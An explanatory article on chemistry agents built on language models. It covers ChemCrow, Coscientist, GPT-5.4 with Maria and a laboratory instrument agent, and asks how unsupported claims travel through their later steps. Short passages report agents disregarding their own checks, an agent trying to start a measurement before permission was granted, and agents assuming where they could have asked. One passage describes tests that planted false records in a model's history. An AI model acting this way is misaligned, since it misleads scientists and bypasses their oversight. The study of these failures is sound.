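# Chemistry agents built on language models, and how unsupported claims pass unnoticed through their later steps

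## How a chemistry agent works, and how an error could travel through it

A chemistry agent is a language model that works on a chemical problem in a loop. It reasons in writing, calls a chemical program or a laboratory instrument, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it reaches an answer or its step limit. Its tasks range from looking up a compound to planning a synthesis and, in some laboratories, having robots carry it out. Two early examples, Coscientist and ChemCrow, appeared in 2023.

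The loop lets the model look up or compute things it would otherwise have to guess. But a sentence the model wrote in step three is also part of what it reads in step thirty. If that sentence had no support and nobody checks it later, a plan, a calculation and a robot's movements may all depend on it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) warns that a wrong molecular formula or formation energy "can silently propagate into downstream decisions". It is fairly easy to see that this can happen, but much less clear how often it does and what stops it.

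### The loop

Software splits a language model's input into tokens, which are fragments of words or symbols, and the model generates text by predicting each new token from the ones before it (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024, *A Review of Large Language Models and Autonomous Agents in Chemistry*). The model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. On its own, the model can write down a boiling point but cannot look one up.

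Most agents get round this with a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*, a name that joins "reasoning" and "acting". In their notation, the agent at step *t* has a context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

which lists everything it has observed (*o*) and done (*a*) so far, and it chooses its next action from that list. The new idea was to count a written thought as an action. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, and no observation comes back from it. All it does is lengthen the list: the next context is the old one plus the thought.

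ChemCrow is a chemistry agent described in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023). Its language model is given the names and descriptions of 18 tools and instructions to write in a fixed format. The model writes a "Thought", then an "Action" that names a tool, then an "Action Input". Text generation then pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, labelled "Observation". The model then starts its next thought. Each request to a program, database or instrument is called a tool call.

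The pattern does reduce invention. Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 200 runs on Wikipedia questions. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the model's failures when it only reasoned, and none when it could also search. But 6% of the correct answers with search still rested on something invented, compared with 14% without it. Even in this early test, a correct answer could depend on an invented step, though the model is long out of date and the questions were not about chemistry.

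An agent therefore has two parts, the language model itself (the base model) and the software around it (the scaffold). The scaffold formats the prompts, routes the tool calls, appends each result to the history and stops the loop. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tried to separate the effects of the two over more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. The base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. They compared only two scaffolds, a ReAct loop and a structured form of tool calling, so the small figure is weak evidence about what a scaffold designed to check claims might achieve.

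### Molecules as text, syntheses as plans

An agent needs a way to write molecules as text. The usual notation is SMILES, which dates from the 1980s and represents a structure as a single line. Ethanol is written CCO, for two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left implicit. Parentheses mark branches, and matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring, so benzene is c1ccccc1.

SMILES suits language models because it is short and chemical software reads it directly. But the string only implies the molecule's structure, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Molecular LLM Agents*. The reader has to reconstruct branches and rings from the sequence, and several strings can stand for the same molecule. Some errors are harmless because the software rejects the string, as it does when a ring digit is missing. Other errors go undetected because they produce a valid string.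 COC, for example, has the same atoms as ethanol but stands for dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature. Li and colleagues warn that without a check at each conversion between formats, an agent may carry on with a different molecule from the one it started with.

Planning a synthesis usually means retrosynthesis, which works backwards from the target molecule. The chemist or program identifies simpler molecules that could combine to give the target, repeats this for each of those molecules, and stops at compounds a supplier sells. Aspirin takes one step back, to salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. Longer routes form a tree with the target at the top, and a mistake about one reaction near the top can make all the steps planned below it useless.

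### From the screen to the bench

Experimental chemists work in a cycle. They design a set of experiments, make the samples, test them on instruments and analyse the measurements, which then shape the next design. A self-driving laboratory automates this cycle, with software choosing the experiments, robots running them, and the results guiding the next choice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) divides the cycle into seven steps. One easily overlooked step is translating the chosen experiment into a protocol that machines can execute, for example by converting "add one millimole" into a volume for a pump.

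Laboratories automated making and testing first, and people still mostly handle the step from analysis to the next design. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, gave that step to an agent. It used an instrument that separates a mixture and weighs the molecules in it to compare oxidants for making an organic dye. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. It could not command the instrument directly, and software checked each request against limits that a researcher had approved.

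Many chemistry agents don't operate laboratory instruments. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) sorts systems by how much they may do, from giving advice that a human carries out, through calling software, up to choosing and running experiments within a predefined safe domain. Writing a plan is not enough to put a system at the top level. The distinction matters because a mistaken sentence that would only make a bad paragraph in an advisory system can waste scarce material or damage equipment in an automated laboratory.

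### One text for everything

The trace is the written record of a run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results. In the simplest agents it is also the working memory, because the model keeps nothing between steps except the text it rereads. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as two operations. The agent first acts on its context *C* to produce an output, *y* = *a*(*C*), and a second operation, *a*′, then updates the context with *y* for later steps. The second operation is the natural place to attach a source or a warning to a claim, but a plain scaffold only appends the output.

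A trace might contain the sentence "the stock solution is 0.50 M", which the model wrote because it seemed likely, and a few lines later a yield of 45% from an instrument. When the model generates its next step, it processes both as tokens in one sequence, using the same computation. Nothing separately records that the first is a guess and the second a measurement. Li and colleagues argue that experimental records should keep their units, settings, sample identifiers and uncertainty attached, rather than being "flattened into unqualified text".

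Tool results carry a label that distinguishes them from the text beside them, and models respond to it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how much weight a model keeps on its earlier preference among answers when it receives a value from outside. On arithmetic problems, that weight was 0.20 to 0.65, where an ideal reasoner would keep it at 1. The weight was lower when the value came as a tool result than when a user stated the same value.

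A language model does not always believe what it has written earlier. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for an item's colour code after planting a wrong code in the history. When the wrong code was in one of the model's own earlier messages, the model never adopted it in any trial he could score. When it was in a tool result, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when he repeated the test four days later. But in a further study, where the prompt announced the records in advance, ordinary text misled the model in 60 of 60 trials and a tool result in 57. These results come from one model on one artificial lookup task, and a planted remark about a colour differs from an assumption inside the agent's own plan.

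The label records where a statement came from, not whether evidence supports it. If an agent gives a calculator a guessed concentration, the calculator returns a volume, which enters the trace as an observation. Bronder describes another route, in a scenario he did not test. An agent saves an unchecked conclusion to its memory store, and days later the store returns it with a record number and a timestamp, so it looks like the result of a lookup. It is also hard to tell from inside the model where a claim came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compared claims that models had memorised with claims they took from a passage in the prompt. When the passage was present, the signals it tested did no better than chance at telling the two apart in all six models.

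Mistakes in an agent's history can also cause new mistakes more directly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 study of long runs, models lasted longer when they were shown less of their own earlier output, which contained errors, although the task did not need long memory. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the study also found that this effect disappears when models reason at length before answering. Such reasoning does not help much with a false premise, however, because a volume calculated carefully from the wrong concentration is still wrong.

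Some newer designs rely less on the conversation history. The agent that Liu and colleagues built re-reads saved laboratory records at every turn, which protects it if the history is garbled or lost, but a wrong entry in those records would also persist.

### A worked example: the wrong stock solution

In this invented example, an agent is comparing two ligands, molecules that bind to the metal in a catalyst and change how well the catalyst works. The reaction joins one molecule of A to one molecule of B, and the plan calls for 1.0 mmol of each. B is added as a weighed solid, while A comes from a stock solution whose concentration the agent has not looked up.

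| Step | What enters the trace | What is true at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The stock of A is 0.50 M (an assumption) | The stock is 0.25 M |
| Calculation | 1.0 mmol ÷ 0.50 M = 2.0 mL | 1.0 mmol would take 4.0 mL |
| Dispensing | 2.0 mL of A delivered | The flask holds 0.50 mmol of A and 1.0 mmol of B |
| Measurement | Yield 45%, on 1.0 mmol of B | 0.45 mmol of product, 90% of what was possible |
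| Decision | 45% against 70% for the second ligand: drop the first | The second ligand ran with a correct stock |

No tool reported an error. The calculator divided correctly, the pump delivered the volume in the protocol, and the instrument measured the product accurately. But the flask held only 0.50 mmol of A, so the yield on 1.0 mmol of B could not exceed 50%. Even before the experiment began, the first ligand could not have matched the other ligand's 70% yield.

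The first ligand is not necessarily the better one. With half the planned A, the flask held twice the intended amount of catalyst for each molecule of A, and an excess of B, and either could have inflated the 90% figure. The agent can't use the two results to compare the ligands, because the reactions were run under different conditions.

The agent could have found a sign of the error by measuring how much A was left over. Its own figures predict 0.55 mmol, but if nothing else happened in the flask, only about 0.05 mmol remained. The agent would then have had to choose the right explanation for the difference, since A might also have decomposed.

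Real agents make assumptions of this sort. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) tested an agent that writes protocols for automated laboratories. In 65 trials on simulated colour mixing, it wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt 97% of the time. Across their tests, the main source of errors was that the agent made assumptions when it could have asked the scientist. In one protocol, it assumed that a balance did not need zeroing. The validation software checks things such as whether a device exists and whether a value is within range, so protocols with such assumptions can pass. Giving the agent a tool for asking the scientist questions may partly solve the problem. With this tool, it noticed missing objectives in another task and asked about them first.

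*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes an agent that did notice a problem. It ran a series of dilutions that should have halved the concentration of a dye at each step, but the plate reader showed reductions of only about 1.4 to 1.8 times. The agent suspected poor mixing and changed the protocol. It could compare the readings with the known result of a twofold dilution. The agent in the invented example has no such reference, because nobody knows the yield of an untried ligand in advance, so 45% looks like a finding.

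### The argument in four premises

An unsupported claim is, roughly, one that nothing available to the agent at that point backs, whether or not it happens to be true. The case for worrying about such claims in chemistry agents comes to this:

1. Agents make unsupported claims.
2. Later steps depend on some of those claims.
3. Tools, other agents and human reviewers miss them.
4. Experiments do not reliably correct them.

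If all four premises hold, an agent can reach a wrong decision from a claim that nobody checked, without any warning. The following sections test each premise separately because the risk is roughly the product of four shares: the share of claims in a run that lack support, the share of those that are false and that a later step relies on, the share of those that get past every check, and the share of those that survive the experiment. If any one of these shares is small, the risk is small too. For example, the assumption about the stock bottle would have been harmless if the bottle had in fact been 0.50 M, or if the agent had used the figure only in a remark.

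The evidence for these premises is mixed. For the first premise, a model tested in *Crucible* (2026), a set of chemistry research tasks for agents, dismissed as "speculative" the idea that an additive might poison a palladium catalyst. It predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%. Some agents in the same tests disregarded their own checks, which bears on the third premise. By contrast, when Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a reliable tool for verifying the colour code and a prompt that invited its use, the model called the tool in all 144 trials and answered correctly every time. On the fourth premise, Ríos-García and colleagues found that in 68% of traces, as labelled by a language model, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. The agent with the dilutions, however, did use its result.

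## What chemistry agents have done so far

The damage an unsupported claim can do depends on what the agent is allowed to decide. In 2023, chemistry agents picked reagents from a plate and wrote code for a pipetting robot. By late 2026, they had proposed research topics, planned thousands of reactions and run an instrument for a working day without a message from anyone. People still made some of the most important decisions, but which ones varied considerably between projects.

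### Coscientist: a planner with four commands

Coscientist's developers built it around GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. One copy of the model, the Planner, ran the loop and could issue four commands:

- GOOGLE passed a question to a second language model, the Web Searcher, which wrote search queries, read pages and sent back an answer.
- DOCUMENTATION found and summarised the relevant parts of equipment manuals.
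- PYTHON ran calculations in an isolated environment, so that a faulty program could not harm the user's computer.
- EXPERIMENT sent code to a robot, or gave a person the procedure to carry out by hand.

The Planner received the output of these commands as a user message, the same kind of message that carried the chemist's request, but ChemCrow labels each tool result as an observation.

The documentation command was important because the robot's heating and shaking module had come out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model had to learn the module's commands from the robot's manual. The software turned each section of the manual into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. It then retrieved the sections whose vectors were closest to that of the Planner's question.

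The developers gave Coscientist six kinds of task: planning syntheses of known compounds, searching hardware manuals, running commands in a remote laboratory, controlling a pipetting robot directly, combining several instruments on one problem, and using earlier data to optimise reactions.

For the synthesis plans, the developers chose seven familiar compounds, including aspirin and ibuprofen, and scored each plan from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. GPT-4 with web search scored 5 in every trial for four of the seven compounds and was the only system to pass on ibuprofen. On ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, however, it scored below some of the other systems. The developers acknowledged that the scoring was subjective.

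The remote laboratory was Emerald Cloud Lab, where machines run experiments from code that customers submit. The lab's programming language was new to GPT-4, so Coscientist used its guide to write code for analysing a caffeine sample. The code ran, but the developers saw from the data that the instrument had injected an air bubble along with the sample. They took this as a sign that cloud laboratories need automatic quality control. The incident is a small real case of the pattern in the stock-solution example.

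Coscientist wrote working protocols for the pipetting robot when asked to do tasks such as colouring every other row of a plate. In a harder test, it had to find out which of three wells held red, yellow and blue solutions, using an instrument that measures how much light a sample absorbs at each wavelength. It succeeded, but only after a person prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light.

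In the best-known demonstration, Coscientist used the modules together to run two cross-couplings, reactions in which a palladium catalyst joins two carbon fragments. One fragment comes from a boronic acid in the Suzuki reaction and from an alkyne in the Sonogashira reaction. People filled a plate with stock solutions of possible ingredients, and Coscientist had to carry out both reactions using only those solutions.

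Coscientist searched the web for typical reaction conditions, chose the right reaction partners, calculated the volumes and wrote a protocol for the robot. The first version used the wrong name for a heating module function. Coscientist looked it up in the manual and corrected the code, which then ran. Chemical analysis of the mixtures found both expected products. People moved the plates between devices by hand, but the developers report that no human made any decisions. Over repeated runs, the agent varied its choice of base and starting material, but it never picked the boronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction.

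The wrong function name was an unsupported claim of about the easiest kind to catch, because code that calls a nonexistent function cannot run. A wrong stock concentration would have gone unnoticed, because the code would still have run. The developers supplied the stocks for this test, so Coscientist had fewer chances to make that kind of mistake than it would in an ordinary laboratory.

The last task involved no new chemistry. The developers took two published sets of reactions in which earlier researchers had measured the yield of every combination of conditions. Coscientist chose conditions, received the recorded yield and chose again, for up to 20 rounds. The score for a round was

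*A* = (*y* − *ȳ*) / (*y*ₘₐₓ − *ȳ*),

where *y* is the yield of the chosen conditions, *ȳ* the average over all combinations and *y*ₘₐₓ the best. Random choices score about 0, the best possible choice scores 1, and a choice that does worse than average scores below 0.

GPT-4's scores rose over the rounds. On the Suzuki data it scored higher than a standard Bayesian optimiser, a statistical method that picks each new experiment using a model fitted to the earlier ones. Giving GPT-4 ten example yields at the start improved its first guesses but not the best result it reached. The developers could not tell whether GPT-4 had seen the data in training, though they would have expected better first guesses if it had.

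### ChemCrow: tools made for chemists

ChemCrow, built by Bran and colleagues, also used GPT-4, but it had 18 tools that experts had designed for organic synthesis, drug discovery and materials, while Coscientist had a few general-purpose modules. ChemCrow used its tools and a robotic chemistry platform to plan and carry out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three organocatalysts, which are small organic molecules that speed up reactions without a metal.

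ChemCrow also guided the discovery of a new chromophore, a molecule or part of a molecule that absorbs light and so gives a material its colour. Making a target that someone has already chosen, as in the four syntheses, requires the agent to find a workable route and carry it out on the robot. Finding a new chromophore also requires someone or something to propose a structure and predict how it will behave, and the prediction can be wrong even if the synthesis goes perfectly. Bran and colleagues claim less autonomy for this work, writing that ChemCrow "guided" the discovery but "planned and executed" the syntheses. Their wider evaluation of the agent used both human experts and a language model as judges.

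### GPT-5.4 and Maria: finding a problem to work on

Coscientist's cross-coupling test began with a specific request and a plate of ingredients. In March 2026, OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one started with the much vaguer goal of improving one of several important classes of reaction. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how they connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry agent, which directs an automated laboratory.

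Scientists asked GPT-5.4 whether a general strategy might improve a given type of reaction. The model generated thousands of proposals and ranked them. Chemists read the top few and chose four to test. Maria then turned each plan into laboratory instructions, ran the reactions in microlitre volumes, analysed the raw data and sent the results back to GPT-5.4.

The most successful proposal concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to form the carbon–nitrogen bonds found in many medicines. The reaction has tended to give low yields when the nitrogen comes from a primary sulfonamide and the carbon from a boronic acid. GPT-5.4 selected this case and suggested adding a mild oxidant, such as TEMPO.

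Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds and compared ten oxidants. Under the best conditions, TEMPO raised the mean yield from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. The improvement is worthwhile, though most yields are still low. Effects seen in very small reactions can vanish at a larger scale, so chemists repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials. The yield rose for 11 of them and more than doubled for eight. In the second round, the system also found that a cheaper relative of TEMPO worked nearly as well.

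In *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026), Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, says that people wrote the prompts, approved the experiments, made small corrections to the procedures, repeated the key reactions by hand and wrote the paper. OpenAI says people also helped to prepare reagents and laboratory supplies.

One of those small corrections could have mattered a lot. Before the experiment started, the chemists told the system to avoid the solvent DMSO because they feared it would react with some of the stronger oxidants in the comparison. If they were right, the plan had wrongly assumed that DMSO would not react with them. The robots could have run that plan without any error, and some oxidants would have looked worse than they were.

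OpenAI presents the discovery more or less as a prediction that the laboratory confirmed. The project's lead at Molecule.one, sjastrzebski, describes a messier history in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. The model made proposals in three phases, and chemists steered it after each one. The idea that led to TEMPO was first about greener solvents, then became a question about how the reaction works, and changed again when the chemists asked the model to keep the starting materials fixed and explore other conditions. The system at first expressed doubt that TEMPO would help. It proposed including TEMPO in the screen as a probe, to learn whether the reaction involved radicals (molecules with an unpaired electron), and the yields turned out to be better.

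The two accounts may describe different stages of the work. But if the second is right, the discovery depended on the size of the screen. The project lead thinks that with fewer reactions available, the model would probably have given TEMPO low priority and missed the effect. A laboratory that can test thousands of combinations can still make a discovery when it is wrong about which ones are promising, but most laboratories can't run experiments on that scale. Molecule.one's laboratory can run 12,000 reactions a week, according to the company's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025). At that rate, the whole screen would take less than a week of the three-month project.

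Molecule.one has since repeated the exercise with Google DeepMind. On 30 November 2026 the companies announced that Gemini 4 and Maria had conceived and validated a new process in 31 days. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes a process that makes carbon-linked frameworks of the kind drug chemists build on. It is a one-pot process, in which the steps take place in a single vessel. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the products do not appear in exactly that form in two large commercial catalogues. This is some evidence of novelty, though a molecule only slightly different from a listed one would also pass this test.

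This time the system helped pick the area of chemistry, planned the experiments, ran them on automated equipment and analysed the results. Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, reports in Ukrainian that the work would have failed without people, although the system took over much of their labour. The companies call it "near-autonomous", the same term OpenAI used in June.

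### Choosing what to measure

Liu and colleagues connected an agent to a laboratory instrument. It had a narrower job than GPT-5.4, and they documented its work more closely. The reaction they studied joins two molecules of a simple starting material into an azo compound, a type of molecule common in dyes. The agent proposed which of the oxidants in stock to compare, and chemists reviewed the design. People then prepared 28 wells on a plate, with six oxidant systems at four amounts each and four controls.

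The agent had to decide which well to measure next and what each measurement meant. It had programs that extract signals from the instrument's files, measure the size of each peak and calculate the mass a given molecule should show. It could also search the literature and run its own Python code. A separate program started the agent's next turn when a finished measurement arrived.

The results needed careful interpretation, because an oxidant can use up the starting material and make something other than the dye. Two of the oxidant systems did this, consuming nearly all the starting material but producing far less dye than potassium permanganate, the best oxidant. An agent that judged by consumption alone would have picked the wrong conditions. The best wells of these two systems and of a third reached only about 7 to 8% of the signal from the best permanganate well, and those of the remaining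 two reached about 1% or less. The measurement uncertainty was too large to rank the three systems at 7 to 8%.

Liu and colleagues checked the agent's answer by analysing the measurements with a script, which gave the same ranking. Three organic chemists judged the agent's identification of the product plausible, and a pure sample of the dye, which the team made separately, matched the signal. The matching rankings are good evidence that the agent did not misread or invent its numbers, but they could not have revealed a badly prepared plate, because the agent and the script used the same measurements. Each condition also had only one well, with no repeat reactions.

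The agent handled uncertainty well in two places. It flagged two wells as probable failed transfers, in which the sample had never properly reached the plate, and neither gave usable data. In the weakest reactions, it found that the isotope pattern did not fit the dye alone, which suggested an impurity under the same peak, so it reported those amounts as upper limits. A later step that used one of these figures would at least have had the warning next to it.

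The software around the agent refused or deferred 12 of the 465 tool calls in the main campaign. In one, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission to do so. The others involved duplicate requests, a full queue, a clash over who was using the instrument, or an attempt to create a campaign that already existed. These checks are useful, but none of them tests a chemical claim, and Liu and colleagues call them operational rather than chemical. One limit was also changed outside the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the record.

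The agent ended up measuring all 28 wells in the physical campaign, so the campaign could not show whether it makes good choices when measurements are scarce. Liu and colleagues tested this afterwards with a simulated instrument that returned the stored file for whichever well the agent picked. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, had to identify the best well.

| Injections allowed | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance with randomly chosen wells |
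|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 to 24 | 7 of 7 | 57 to 86% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It never named a well as best without measuring it. When the budget covered the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st injection. That was a single run, but it suggests that the agent's strategy depends on the limits people set.

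Random order is a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The best well held permanganate at the highest of the four amounts, so measuring each of the six oxidants once at its highest amount would have found it within six injections. That rule is easy to pick in hindsight, and it might have done poorly on a different plate. Still, the result shows that the agent can make sensible choices on this plate, but not whether it chooses better than a simple schedule would.

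### Who set the tasks, and what counted as success

In all of these projects, the people who built the system also chose what to try it on, as is normal for a first demonstration. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, class Coscientist and ChemCrow as controlled physical experiments, which can show that something is feasible with a particular apparatus. They regard such experiments as much weaker evidence about large-scale use, repeated unattended operation, rare hazards or a move to other instruments. They add that companies' accounts of their own systems lack independent replication and a full count of the attempts behind the reported successes.

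The Chan–Lam project shows how a success rate can mislead when it covers only selected ideas. OpenAI discloses that the laboratory confirmed two of the other three proposals and disproved the last, though it was still analysing those results when it published. That makes three successes out of four, but chemists had picked those four from the top of a list of thousands of GPT-5.4's ideas, and nobody knows how the rest would have done. Four outside chemists reviewed the work and supported the claim that it was new, but their review doesn't show that another laboratory would get the same yields.

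The builders also mostly scored their systems by whether they produced the expected product, raised the yield, or ranked the right oxidant first. These results matter, but they are a poor guide to whether the reasoning behind them was sound. The project lead at Molecule.one found GPT-5.4's account of the reaction mechanism sometimes unclear or simplistic, and the yields would have been just as good if that account were wrong. A wrong mechanism would cause problems later, if someone used it to choose the next set of experiments.

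To find out how many of an agent's claims had support, someone would have to check each claim in its trace. For the Chan–Lam work, outsiders have a 9,574-word version of the model's reasoning, which OpenAI describes as rewritten and sjastrzebski describes as abridged. Molecule.one has published the protocols and bench results, but Byrski told Buntz there was no plan to release the raw data from the automated reactions. Liu and colleagues' system keeps an ordered record of every tool call with its inputs and result, which is much closer to what such a check would need.

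## What makes a claim unsupported

A claim is a statement that someone could check, such as "this molecule contains an amide" or "the stock solution is 0.50 M". It is unsupported if nothing in the agent's task text, tool outputs, measurements or retrieved sources up to that point backs it. A claim that follows from these by sound reasoning also has support. For example, an agent that looks up a concentration and divides correctly has support for the volume it calculates.

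The agent's own earlier statements don't count as support for a claim, because otherwise the agent could support a guess by repeating it. An old conclusion retrieved from a memory store doesn't count either, as in Bronder's scenario.

A claim can also gain support late. If the agent guesses a concentration at step 3 and looks it up at step 10, the claim is supported from then on, but anything the agent did with it in between relied on a guess.

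### False claims, hallucinations, unfaithful explanations and guesses

Whether a claim is true depends on the world, and whether it has support depends on the evidence the agent has. The two can come apart in both directions, as they do when an agent writes "the stock is 0.50 M":

| What the agent did | What the bottle holds | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed it | 0.25 M | No | No |
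| Assumed it | 0.50 M | No | Yes |
| Read it on the label | 0.50 M | Yes | Yes |
| Read it on the label, which is wrong | 0.25 M | Yes | No |

People who label errors in traces often look only for false claims. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for the first false step in 237 solutions that language models wrote to hard physics questions. Their rules do not count a plausible claim as an error merely because it lacks justification. That is sensible for marking physics, but the resulting count leaves out every assumption that happened to be right.

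The distinction between unsupported and false claims hardly matters for some claims. If the task gives a molecule's structure, that structure settles whether the molecule contains an amide, so a claim about the amide is supported exactly when it is true. This makes structural claims much easier to check than claims about a yield or a bottle.

"Hallucination" is the more common word, but researchers use it for different things. *SureRoute technical report* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a chemical hallucination as a synthesis route that looks valid but fails, for instance because the wrong part of the molecule reacts. A route could fail like that even if each step had good precedents. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for four kinds of error. Faults in the final answer carry 60% of the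 weight in its overall score, so a model can get a high hallucination score mainly by giving wrong answers. The paper's separate score for invented claims in the reasoning is the relevant one here.

An explanation is unfaithful if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. *MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026) treats this as a different problem from invented chemistry. For example, a model might recognise aspirin from a description and then write a derivation that played no part in the answer. The explanation would be unfaithful even if every statement in the derivation were true and well supported. The opposite case, where an explanation faithfully reports a false claim that led to the answer, is more dangerous for an agent because the mistake has already affected the answer.

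A guess is less of a problem when the agent marks it as one. "The stock is probably 0.50 M, to be confirmed" asserts less than "the stock is 0.50 M", so it needs less evidence. But the marking can be lost when the agent enters 0.50 into a calculator, which has no field for "to be confirmed" and returns 2.0 mL. The agent keeps the guess visible if it then writes "2.0 mL if the stock is 0.50 M", but makes an unsupported claim if it writes "2.0 mL contains 1.0 mmol". GPT-5.4's proposal to include TEMPO as a probe remained a guess, because the plan was to run the reactions and see what happened.

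### Four hard cases

A correct claim made from memory still counts as unsupported here. Suppose an agent writes that the molar mass of aspirin is 180.16 g/mol without looking it up or calculating it. The figure is right and probably appeared many times in the model's training data, but a reader of the trace can't tell a well-remembered constant from an invented one without checking. This rule may seem harsh because it covers even facts no chemist would look up, such as the boiling point of water, and it means that many unsupported claims are harmless.

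A correct guess is unsupported if no available evidence settles the matter. The case is less obvious when the evidence is available but the model doesn't use it. For example, a model might report three rings in a SMILES string because similar molecules usually have three. The string supports the claim even though the model guessed, so the claim counts as supported. The definition concerns the available evidence, not the process inside the model.

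To test how models reach their answers, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, ask them to count a feature of a molecule and, separately, to list the atoms that belong to it. Guessing the count correctly does not help a model list the atoms. Among the ten best models, accuracy was about 5 to 30% lower, in relative terms, on the lists than on the counts. Bartmann and colleagues conclude that the models got most correct counts by finding the feature in the structure.

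A claim can be written in confident, orderly prose and still be unsupported. *TRACE* (2026), a method for scoring how well a model argues, gives low scores to hesitant reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck, but it can also give high scores to well-organised reasoning that is wrong. In one chemistry example, the model cited evidence, drew conclusions from it and double-checked its work, but it reasoned validly from a wrong premise to a wrong answer.

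A claim is unsupported when the agent reports a prediction as a measurement. For example, a program predicts a yield of 62%, and the agent writes that the measured yield was 62%. The number came from a tool, but the tool's output supports only the claim that the program predicted 62%, since nobody measured the yield.

MolLean keeps part of this distinction. It is a language in which a model writes its chemical steps so that a program can check them. Its core program decides some structural claims, such as the number of rings, directly from the molecule. It requests other values from an outside provider, such as the open-source chemistry toolkit RDKit, and tests the claim against the reply. RDKit's replies may be estimates. For example, it uses a formula to calculate logP, which describes how much more readily a compound dissolves in an oily solvent than in water, from the compound's structure.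 That value would support a claim about the calculated logP, but not one about a measured logP.

The source that supports a claim can itself be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues took their questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test for language models. Of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that looked up one of those answers would have had support for a false claim.

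A claim can count as supported even if its source is wrong. If the source had to be right too, nobody could apply the rule without already knowing the truth. Missing and wrong sources also need different remedies, since an agent can fix a missing source by looking something up, but exposing a wrong one takes a second source or a measurement. The definition therefore leaves out some serious errors, such as a mislabelled bottle, that could ruin an experiment as thoroughly as a guess.

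### Counting invented functional groups

Li, Ren and colleagues found a way to measure support for a narrow class of claims, mainly those about functional groups. These are small arrangements of atoms, such as carboxylic acids and amides, that largely determine how a molecule reacts. Their program separates a model's reasoning from its answer and uses a library of rules to find the groups, ring systems and classes of molecule mentioned in the reasoning. RDKit then searches the relevant molecules for the matching pattern of atoms and bonds, so no language model is needed to judge the result.

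The unsupported fraction of a trace is

*u* = 1 − (1/*m*) Σ *g*(*c*ᵢ),

where *m* is the number of claims the program found, *c*ᵢ is one of those claims, and *g*(*c*ᵢ) is 1 if something backs it and 0 if nothing does.

Suppose a model receives a written description of aspirin and has to produce the SMILES string. Its reasoning mentions a carboxylic acid, an ester, a benzene ring and an amide, and its answer, CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, is correct. Aspirin has the acid, the ester and the ring, but it can't have an amide because it contains no nitrogen. Three of the four claims are supported, so *u* = 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

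In the tests, the chemistry model Chem-R wrote about nitrogen atoms in its reasoning and then gave the correct molecule, which contains no nitrogen.

Li, Ren and colleagues calculate their score by multiplying *u* by 75 for this task and by 60 for the others, so the aspirin trace would score 18.75. Their scores are therefore not percentages, although they also report the share of fabricated claims.

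What can back a claim depends on the task:

| Task | What can back a claim |
|---|---|
| Description to molecule | Groups named in the description, the model's own answer, the reference molecule |
| Molecule to description | The molecule in the question |
| Retrosynthesis | The target molecule, the starting materials the model proposes |
| Designing and editing molecules | Any molecule supplied, groups named in the instructions, the model's own answer |

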